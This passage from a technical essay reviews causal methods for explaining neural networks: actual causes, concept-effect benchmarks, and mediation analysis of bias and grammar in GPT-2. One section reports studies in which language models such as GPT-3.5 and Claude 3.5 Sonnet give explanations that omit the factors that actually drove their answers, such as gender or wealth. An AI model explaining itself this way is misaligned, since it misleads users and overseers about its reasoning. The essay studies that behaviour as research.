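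A second applicant has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, and no negative cashflow. With the causal model, low income is a cause by itself, because a higher income would also change this applicant's expenses and cashflow. If the analysis treats the features as independent, it finds no single feature that is a cause and returns three pairs of features instead.

Finding every cause is difficult because each of the 28 features can be part of the cause, be part of the contingency or follow its equation, which gives up to 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations. The algorithm leaves many features undecided and calculates a range that must contain the network's output. If every output in the range gives the original decision, the algorithm discards all combinations of the undecided features. If every output gives a different decision, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it decides one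 more feature and recalculates the range.

On synthetic problems with a time limit of 180 seconds, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 features, while an exhaustive search did so only up to 20. At 20 features, the algorithm took a median of 5.8 seconds and the exhaustive search took 92. Every run with 34 features exceeded the limit. Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause and 18.3% had none, so an explanation with a single cause often leaves out others. Treating the features as independent recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes.

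Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households in the US food-assistance programme SNAP for checks on benefit errors. They derived the causal model from the programme's regulations, which is a firmer basis than a guessed graph because the rules define many of the dependencies between quantities. The median number of causes per flagged household was 23 with the causal model and 50 without it. According to the causal model, 14.9% of the causes found without it were spurious.

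Twenty-three causes are still too many for most people to use, and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* is one way to rank them. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of features in the smallest contingency the cause needs. In the loan example, high expenses need no contingency and have a responsibility of 1, while negative cashflow needs one feature held in place and has a responsibility of 0.5.

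## The effect of a concept: restaurant reviews and edited images

A loan application has a separate input for income, so an analyst can change the income by overwriting one number. In a restaurant review, good service has no input of its own and affects the text through words scattered across many tokens. To set the service, the analyst needs the review that the same diner would have written after the same meal with a better waiter. Images raise the same difficulty, because no single pixel records whether a bicycle is present.

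Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, extend the ATE to such cases. They treat concepts as causes of the image, and the image as the cause of the output:

concepts = h(noise)

image = g(concepts, further noise)

output = f(image)

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

The CaCE depends on both the network f and g, the process by which the world turns concepts into pixels. We know f exactly, but nobody can write down g for ordinary photographs. Pasting a car into a street scene is one choice of g, and the way cars normally come to appear there is another, so the same network can have two different CaCEs for "car". The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails when two concepts exclude each other.

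### A colour that the network ignores

In the simplest dataset that Goyal and colleagues use, each image contains one red or green bar, which a network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. In a biased version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars are red.

Suppose there are 100 red bars and 100 green bars, and the network classifies them all correctly by orientation alone. If 90 of the red bars and 10 of the green bars are horizontal, the mean output for "horizontal" is 0.9 among red bars and 0.1 among green ones, an observed difference of 0.8. Repainting a bar never changes the output, so the CaCE of colour is zero.

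The network that Goyal and colleagues trained on the biased data learned to ignore colour. TCAV, a 2018 method that scores concepts by directions in a network's activations, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

### A generative model in place of the intervention

Repainting a bar is easy, but changing the hair colour of a person in a photograph requires a model that can generate images. Goyal and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder turns a code, a class label and a concept value back into an image. They train it on the same data as the classifier and estimate the CaCE in two ways:

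- They draw a random code, decode it once with the concept and once without it, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two images.
- They encode a real image, decode it with the concept switched, and compare the classifier's output for the new image with its output for the real one. This also gives individual effects.

The VAE adds errors of its own. It learns from data in which concepts are correlated, so if bicycles usually appear with cars, it may add a car when it generates a bicycle. The estimated effect of "bicycle" then includes the classifier's response to the car. The second method also compares a real image with a generated one, so any detail the decoder loses can affect the result.

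Goyal and colleagues measured these errors on images they could edit exactly. In addition to the bars, they used photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasted an object into some of them, and trained a network to tell the rooms apart. The table gives the percentage of each class that was red or contained the object.

| Dataset | True CaCE | Random code | Encoded image | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
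| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The random-code estimates were close to the true values, while the encoded-image estimates were often half as large or less. The observed difference was always too high. On a third dataset, of coloured handwritten digits, both VAE methods came within 0.005 of the true values.

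These are favourable conditions for a VAE, since the concepts are a colour and an object pasted at a fixed size and place. The only test on a naturally occurring concept measured the effect of blonde hair on a network that classified photographs of celebrities as male or female. The true effect is unknown, so the researchers compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another image generator. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, StarGAN gave 0.52, the random-code method 0.59 and the encoded-image method 0.51, while the observed difference was 0.75. The agreement is encouraging, but both generators could be wrong in the same way, for example by altering make-up along with hair.

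Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for cases without a known answer. The class label should have a large effect, and a meaningless concept assigned at random should have none. On the coloured digits, the label's effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and the random concept's effect was 0.003. They warn that passing both checks doesn't show that an estimate is right.

### Reviews edited by hand

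People can edit text more reliably than a VAE can edit photographs. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) starts with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Paid crowdworkers edited one aspect of each review (the food, service, ambiance or noise). They aimed to make the aspect positive, make it negative, or remove any sign of the diner's opinion of it, while keeping everything else constant. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled every aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

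In one of their simplified examples, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has a rating of 4. Editing it to make the lobster terrible lowers the rating to 2, and making the waiter friendly instead raises it to 5.

The effect of an edit on a model is f(edited review) − f(original review), which Abraham and colleagues call the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). The same calculation works for any two versions of a review that differ in one aspect, and the average over many pairs estimates the CaCE. Replacing the model's output with the crowdworkers' ratings gives the aspect's effect on human readers. The table compares these readers with BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to predict the number of stars.

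| Change from negative to positive | Readers' rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. BERT ranks the aspects in the right order, but it responds about 45% more strongly to service than readers do.

The averages also depend on which reviews they cover. Removing a negative opinion of the food raises the readers' rating by an average of 1.37 stars, and removing a positive one lowers it by 1.02. For any one review, the changes from negative to unmentioned and from unmentioned to positive must add up to the direct change from negative to positive. The averages for the two steps add up to 2.39 stars, but the average direct change is only 1.84, because each average comes from a different set of pairs and so has a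 different reference distribution.

### What an edit has to preserve

An edit should change only the concept and whatever follows from it. Almost all of the edits in CEBaB made the intended change, since the majority label matched the goal in 99% of cases. But an edit can also change something else. In one pair on ambiance, a diner "hated" an afternoon at the restaurant in the negative version and "loved" it in the version that was supposed to express no view of the ambiance. The rating rises from 1 to 5, and the four-star difference is all counted as the effect of ambiance, although the edit reversed the diner's whole opinion.

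The concept also has to be well defined, as the consistency condition requires. "Positive food" covers both an acceptable meal and an outstanding one. In 176 cases, CEBaB contains two edits of the same review made with the same goal, and their ratings mostly differed by no more than one star. A one-star difference is modest on a five-star scale, but it is larger than the average effect of the restaurant-noise concept.

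Finally, the edited input has to be realistic, or it raises the same doubts that impossible feature combinations raise about marginal Shapley values. Reviews written by people are fairly likely to be realistic, more so than a blurred face from a VAE.

### Scoring explanation methods

Abraham and colleagues collected the pairs mainly to test methods that claim to explain models by concepts. Each method predicts how an edit will change the model's probabilities for the five star ratings, and its error is the distance between the predicted change and the measured one. One distance compares only direction, another only size, and a third compares both. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

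| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matched review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Observed difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

A simple baseline replaces the edited review with a matched one, which is another diner's review that has the aspect labels the edited review should have. S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label. ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values for concepts, and INLP removes the directions in the model's internal representation that a linear classifier can use to predict the concept.

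Abraham and colleagues emphasise that most methods can't beat the baseline. This is clearest for the size of the effect. INLP does about as well as the baseline on direction, and S-Learner does better on the combined measure. The comparison is also uneven, because the baseline and S-Learner use information about which way the aspect changes and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM have neither, which partly explains their poor scores. Even so, the best combined error, 0.74, isn't far below the 0.94 for random guessing.

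### Removing a concept by retraining

CausaLM avoids editing text altogether. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, change the language model's representation of the text instead. They continue training the model with an adversarial task, which rewards it for representations from which a second classifier can't recover the concept. An additional task preserves information about a possible confounder. They then train a new output classifier on the altered representation. The resulting average is the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE):

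TReATE = mean over texts x of [f′(φ′(x)) − f(φ(x))]

φ and f are the original representation and classifier, and φ′ and f′ are the retrained ones. Without the average, the same difference gives an individual effect, which is what Abraham and colleagues tested. The method can estimate the effect of removing a concept but not of reversing it, since the training only teaches the model to forget.

Another problem is that f′ is a different classifier and can make up for the missing concept. Suppose a model gives 3 points for good food and 1 for good service, and the two agree in 90% of reviews. A new classifier given only the service will learn to give 3.7 points when the service is good, because the food is then usually good too. The score of a review that praises both therefore drops by only 0.3 points, from 4 to 3.7, whereas changing the food to bad in the original model would lower it by 3.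 This example is consistent with Abraham and colleagues' suspicion that staying close to the original model helps a method on CEBaB.

### Matching and machine-written edits

Language models can now write the edits themselves. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompt a large language model to change one concept in a text while keeping confounding concepts fixed. Because this requires a model call for every explanation, they also propose a matching method that requires less computation, similar to the baseline in CEBaB. It searches existing texts for a close match with the desired concept value, using a similarity measure learned with the language model's help.

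In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) instead train a second model to imitate how the model being explained responds to both original and edited texts. They then use the second model for the explanation.

On CEBaB, machine-written edits beat matching. But CEBaB's correct answers also come from edits, written by people, so a language model can score well by editing as a person would. CEBaB can't show whether people's edits match what the diner would have written after a different meal.

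### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, address this by generating the texts from a structural causal model that they wrote themselves. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, forum posts for detecting diseases, and personal statements for screening job applicants. Each has at least eight concepts linked by explicit equations. This one, slightly simplified, assigns a nurse's department:

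department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

If a male nurse (gender = 1) has race code 0 and the noise is 0.7, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To make the nurse female, Toker and colleagues keep the noise at 0.7, set gender to 0 and recalculate. The sum is now 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. They do the same for any other concepts that depend on gender. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes the new interview from the updated values.

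The effect of gender here includes its effect through the department, just as the effect of a degree could include its effect through income. CEBaB's edits hold the other aspects fixed, so they leave out such indirect effects.

The two interviews should also share everything that the concepts don't determine. Toker and colleagues therefore give GPT-4o the same template and the same facts about the nurse's life both times, and turn off random sampling, which could produce two unrelated stories. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the language model itself as a set of structural equations, so the randomness in its sampling becomes a noise variable that can be held fixed.

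Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. In the table, *Error* is the mean of the three distances from CEBaB. *Order* is how often a method correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on a class probability, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
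| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

These results reverse the ranking from CEBaB, and machine-written edits order the effects about as well as chance. Toker and colleagues explain that a language model edits according to its own assumptions, without access to the equations that generated the data. Matching retrieves texts that those equations produced. This explanation is plausible, but matching's advantage then depends on having plenty of texts from the right source. GPT-4o wrote all the texts that matching retrieves, while Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits, so differences in style may also have contributed.

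The prompts are a smaller weakness. Toker and colleagues say that the best prompt for the edits names the concepts that may change as a consequence and those that must not. But in their comparison on the job applications, a prompt to keep every other concept fixed did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54. The difference between the prompts is too small to explain the gap between the edits and matching.

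The best matching method also has an advantage on some models. It measures similarity with DeBERTa, a small language model trained on the same prediction task. Its error was 0.16 when explaining a DeBERTa trained on that task, but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o. Matching on general text similarity had an error of 0.53 for GPT-4o.

LIBERTy can also measure how strongly a model responds to each concept, scored as the total absolute change in the class probabilities. Toker and colleagues report that some language models, such as GPT-4o, respond very little to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to avoid bias. The figures only partly support this. For gender, GPT-4o scored 0.21 on the job applications and 0.59 on the nurse interviews, below the true effects of 0.37 and 1.27 in the equations. For race, however, it scored 0.72 on the nurse interviews, the highest of the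 five models and above the true effect of 0.48. A weak response could also be explained by the fact that GPT-4o was never trained on these datasets, so it could not have learned their invented relationships.

Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their equations don't describe the real world, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful to the model. This is a good defence of LIBERTy as a test of explanation methods, but it doesn't extend to the size of an effect. A screening model that never used gender directly could still show an effect of gender, because the equations make gender influence education and work experience. The texts also don't always express their concepts. Human readers recognised 100% of the concept values in the disease posts but only 84.7% in the job applications.

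### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Researchers can also use concept effects to check a language model's explanations of its own decisions. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

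The method gives every concept in a question two scores. The first, the causal effect, is the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions after and before an edit, averaged over the possible edits. Swapping the candidates' genders raised the share of answers choosing the first candidate from 26% to 70%, a divergence of 0.42. The second is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence, which was zero for gender. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question. GPT-4o finds the concepts and writes the edits. Because each question has only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information across questions.

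Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each version of a question. The ranges are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

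The oldest model has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

The individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this can't be determined, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their training against harmful answers, but their explanations left this out.

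For GPT-4o, wealth had an effect of 0.64 but appeared in none of the explanations, while the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them. The plain correlation over the question's three concepts is −0.5, and pooling changes it to −0.34. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three effects were about 0.03, so its score of 0.45 depends on tiny differences between them and on the other questions.

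In a medical question about a teenager who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, whose removal had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. Comparing these effects assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, but symptoms often overlap. If two findings support the same diagnosis, removing only one may change nothing, as with the two routes to approval under the OR lender. An honest explanation that cites both would then look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail for correlated concepts and suggest editing several concepts at once.

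## Gender bias in GPT-2: separating direct from indirect effects

Swapping two candidates' genders can show that a language model's answer depends on gender, but not which parts of the network carry that influence. *Causal mediation analysis* estimates how much of the effect passes through each part. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models, with individual neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

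### Four runs of one prompt

A model can continue the prompt "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues measure its preference by a ratio:

y = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

For "nurse", the stereotypical pronoun is "she". In the paper's example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" has 22.4%, so y, the ratio of "he" to "she", is about 0.14. A model with no preference would have a ratio of 1. The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man", which changes the probabilities to 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she" and raises y to 13.1. For a stereotypically male profession such as doctor, the replacement is "woman" and y is the ratio of "she" to "he".

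Let z be the activation of one neuron at the position of the word "nurse". We can write y(man, z_nurse) for the ratio when the prompt contains "man" but the neuron keeps the value it had with "nurse". The three effects are then:

total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

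Vig and colleagues divide by the original ratio because it varies widely between prompts, and they average each effect over many prompts. The total effect in the example is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Computing all three effects takes four runs:

| Run | Word in the prompt | Neuron's value | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | its own | baseline for all three effects |
| 2 | man | its own | total effect |
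| 3 | man | copied from run 1 | direct effect |
| 4 | nurse | copied from run 2 | indirect effect |

Runs 3 and 4 are both activation patching: run 3 is denoising and run 4 is noising.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues use longer prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, and the anti-stereotypical one is "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". The mediator is a head's attention weights at the pronoun, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word. To measure a head's indirect effect, they run the "she" prompt with that head's weights from the "he" prompt. To measure the direct effect, they run the "he" prompt with the weights from the "she" prompt. Swapping the weights changes how much the head draws on each word,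 but not the information it draws from that word.

### What the total effect measures

The neuron experiments combine 17 templates with 169 professions, which gives 2,873 prompts. The head experiments use two existing collections, with 160 suitable examples from Winobias and 44 from Winogender in the main versions. The table shows mean total effects for five sizes of GPT-2.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Heads | Professions | Winobias, filtered | Winobias, unfiltered |
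|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil | 82 | 72 | 130.9 | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| Small | 117 | 144 | 112.3 | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| Medium | 345 | 384 | 116.0 | 0.774 | 0.474 |
| Large | 774 | 720 | 96.9 | 0.751 | 0.427 |
| XL | 1,558 | 1,200 | 225.2 | 1.049 | 0.660 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias results mostly support this, with or without filtering. The filter removes examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive effect, so it inflates the averages, most of all for the smallest model. On the professions data, only the XL model has a clearly larger effect than the others.

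A more basic problem is that the total effect for professions measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still prefer "he" after "the man". With a ratio of 13.1 for "man", its total effect would be 12.1. A total effect of zero would mean that the model prefers "he" as strongly after "the nurse" as after "the man". In the example, knowledge of what "man" means multiplies the ratio by 13.1, and the stereotype about nurses accounts for a further factor of about 7.

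A model could therefore have a larger total effect because it is better at matching "he" to "man". A control with random weights had a total effect of 0.12, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a model learns both the grammar and the stereotype during training. Comparisons between professions are safer, since the ratio for "man" is the same whichever profession it replaces. Total effects on a log scale correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

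### A few heads and neurons

In GPT-2 Small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an indirect effect on Winobias as patching all of them. The first six heads that a greedy search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the three strongest heads attended to the stereotypical candidate (the nurse), another to the words after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate (the farmer). Vig and colleagues call the effect *sparse*, meaning that a small part of the network accounts for most of it.

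Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, and the search picks the heads that increase it most, so a few heads can match the total effect even though others also matter. For example, if four heads had effects of 5, 5, 3 and −3, the first two would match the total of 10.

Patching a subset of about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of the neurons in that subset were in the word embeddings or the first layer. A word's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it before any layer has processed it. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so it must reproduce the whole effect in any model. In GPT-2 Small, the embedding has 768 values, about 8% of the neurons in the experiment. Matching the effect with about half that many neurons is a real finding, but it is less striking when compared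 with 8% than with 100%.

The neurons' individual effects in GPT-2 Small add up to 4.0, but patching them all together has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret the gap as synergy between neurons. However, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so contributions that add in the logit difference multiply in the ratio. If 475 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.01, their individual effects would add up to 4.75, but their joint effect would be about 112. Measuring effects on the probability ratio could therefore produce a gap of this size even if no neuron changed another's contribution to the logits.

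The gap is much smaller for attention heads, where the sum of individual effects differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%. Vig and colleagues take this as evidence that heads work mostly independently. The total effects on Winobias are also much smaller, and for small changes, multiplying ratios gives almost the same result as adding effects.

The attention head results largely carried over to two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They were less consistent for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. In the largest BERT model, the effect looked sparse under one method of scoring continuations but not another.

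### Why studies of people need cross-world independence

Run 3 combines the prompt from one situation with a neuron's value from another. The equivalent for a patient is much harder to arrange. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses a drug that causes headaches, which lead some patients to take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug's natural direct effect compares a patient's outcome without the drug to the same patient's outcome with the drug but with only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Nobody can observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken if untreated.

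A randomised trial doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all patients would take aspirin without the drug, and all of them would take it with the drug. Half of the patients would recover if they took both, and nobody would recover otherwise. In one population, the patients who can recover are those who would take aspirin anyway, so the natural direct effect is 0.5. In another, they are those who would take aspirin only because of the drug. They don't recover if their aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, so the natural direct effect is 0.

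A trial that randomises the drug gives the same results in both populations, as does a trial that randomises both drug and aspirin. To choose an answer, researchers need an assumption called *cross-world independence*. Writing Y(x, m) for a patient's outcome with treatment x and aspirin level m, and M₀ for the aspirin they would take without treatment, it requires that

Y(x, m) is independent of M₀, for every x and m

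The assumption can also hold only among patients who share certain recorded characteristics. It is "cross-world" because Y(1, m) belongs to a world where the patient gets the drug and M₀ to a world where they don't. If it holds for the whole population, the average direct effect is:

Σ_m [E(Y | do(X = 1, M = m)) − E(Y | do(X = 0, M = m))] · P(M = m | do(X = 0))

Experiments can estimate every term in the formula. In the example, it gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is wrong for both populations because in both, the ability to recover is related to the habit of taking aspirin.

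This assumption is unnecessary for a network, because its activations follow from the prompt and the weights. A researcher can read a neuron's value on "nurse" and write it into the run on "man". This produces the exact mixed outcome for that prompt, and the researcher can then average these measured outcomes over prompts. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) cautions that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. Patching meets this requirement, although it may create a combination of activations that no real prompt produces.

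### Why the two parts need not add up

As with y = ab when b always equals a, the direct and indirect effects can add up to less than the total. They can even both be zero. Suppose that M = v and Y = v·M:

- Total effect: both v and M change from 0 to 1, so Y rises from 0 to 1. The effect is 1.
- Natural direct effect: v becomes 1 but M stays at 0, so Y stays at 0. The effect is 0.
- Natural indirect effect: M becomes 1 but v stays at 0, so Y stays at 0. The effect is 0.

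Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The whole benefit comes from the combination, so neither the natural direct effect nor the natural indirect effect includes it.

Pearl also proves an identity that always holds:

total effect (0 → 1) = natural direct effect (0 → 1) − natural indirect effect (1 → 0)

The last term measures the effect of changing M to the value it would have if v were 0, while v stays at 1. In the example, this change lowers Y from 1 to 0, so the term is −1 and the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. For a linear function, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

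Denoising measures the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, noising puts M = 1 into a run with v = 0 and changes nothing. Denoising restores M = 0 in a run with v = 1 and removes the entire output. A researcher who reported only the noising result would conclude that M doesn't matter, while one who reported only the denoising result would credit M with the whole effect.

Whether the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect also depends on the scale. Suppose that setting a neuron to its value from the "man" prompt doubles the pronoun ratio whichever word the prompt contains. In the "nurse" prompt, this raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, so the indirect effect is 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. Keeping the neuron's "nurse" value in the "man" prompt halves the ratio from 13.1 to 6.55, so the direct effect is 6.55/0.14 − 1, or about 46. These add up to 47, about half of the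 total effect of 93. If we took logarithms of the ratios instead, the two effects would add up exactly to the total.

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads did approximately add up to the total, and they explain when to expect this. Replacing the mediator's value must change the outcome by the same amount under both prompts:

y(man, z_man) − y(man, z_nurse) = y(nurse, z_man) − y(nurse, z_nurse)

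For the heads, "man" and "nurse" stand for the "he" and "she" prompts. The equality is a *no-interaction* condition. Vig and colleagues divided both sides by the original ratio and compared them for every head and Winobias example. A fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. The condition therefore held approximately for these heads in GPT-2, though mediation analysis does not guarantee it.

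### An incorrect proof in CausalPrune

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use mediation analysis in *CausalPrune* to speed up models that answer questions about images. Their method discards image tokens that have little effect on the answer. They state that a token's total effect equals its natural direct effect plus its natural indirect effect, and they derive this in their appendix "under the cross-world independence assumption".

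The derivation is wrong. Let v = 1 if the token is present and v = 0 if the method masks it, and write M₁ and M₀ for the corresponding values of the mediator. The total effect always splits as follows:

Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₀) = [Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀)] + [Y(1, M₁) − Y(1, M₀)]

The first bracket is the natural direct effect, and the second is the effect of changing the mediator while the token is present. Zheng and colleagues replace the second with Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀), the effect of changing the mediator while the token is absent. This substitution is valid only if the token and the mediator do not interact.

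Cross-world independence doesn't guarantee that the total effect equals the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. It concerns how potential outcomes and mediator values vary together across cases, which determines whether data can identify the average effects. It doesn't restrict how v and M combine to produce Y. In the example with M = v and Y = v·M, every potential value is a constant, and constants are independent, so the assumption holds, but the total effect is still 1 and the sum of the natural effects is still 0. The appendix also calls the assumption "composition", but Pearl uses that term for a different principle, that setting the mediator to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing.

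The definitions are also inconsistent. An effect through the token's own hidden state is direct in the main text, where the mediators are the other tokens' hidden states, but indirect in the appendix, where that hidden state is itself the mediator.

This mistake doesn't invalidate the speed and accuracy results, because the algorithm never computes the natural effects. It scores a token at each chosen layer by multiplying an estimate of how sensitive the output is to the token's hidden state by an estimate of how much that state would change without the token. Removing the mediation component lowered average benchmark performance only from 63.2 to 63.0. But the mistake does undermine the claim that the layer scores come from a valid decomposition. For example, an image token that matters only in combination with its effect on other tokens would have a large total effect but no natural effects.

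### Verbs and sums

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. Their prompts stop just before a verb, as in "The athlete". The outcome is the probability of the wrong verb form ("confuse") divided by that of the right one ("confuses"). The intervention changes a singular subject to plural or the reverse. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

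When the verb directly followed its subject, the total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender, and did not consistently increase with model size. The neurons' indirect effects rose from layer to layer. When other words came between subject and verb, the indirect effects peaked at the embeddings and in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. A single adverb was enough to produce this second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 probably has separate mechanisms for adjacent and distant verbs.

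Part of this difference may come from the architecture. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the position of the profession word. If Finlayson and colleagues likewise patched neurons at the subject's position, the top layer could not affect a distant verb in any model of this kind, because no attention heads remain to carry the information forward. When the verb immediately follows the subject, the model predicts it from the subject's position, so the top layer can affect it directly. The fall to zero would then not be evidence of a separate mechanism, though the upper-middle peak would still need an explanation.

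Finlayson and colleagues also found that similar sentence structures shared more of their most influential neurons, although they show this for the layer in each model that best fits the expected pattern. Their analysis of attention heads produced no consistent results, unlike the one in the gender experiments. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching to study mechanisms that different constructions share, partly because methods that need extra training can overfit.

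Testing neurons one at a time is impractical in models with billions of parameters, so in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched the output of a whole MLP or attention layer at one position. They mainly studied GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They ran two questions that differed only in their numbers, copied an activation from the first run into the second, and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the first question's answer.

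The largest effects at the end of the prompt were in attention layers 11 to 18 and in MLP layers around layer 20. To test what these layers carry, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, patching a layer should still have an effect if the layer carries the numbers in the question, but little effect if it carries the answer. The effect of the late MLP layers dropped sharply, while the pattern across attention layers hardly changed. They conclude that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers produce the answer.

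Their formula could explain some of the drop. It averages the relative rise in the probability of one answer, r, and the relative fall in that of the other, r′:

indirect effect = ½ [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

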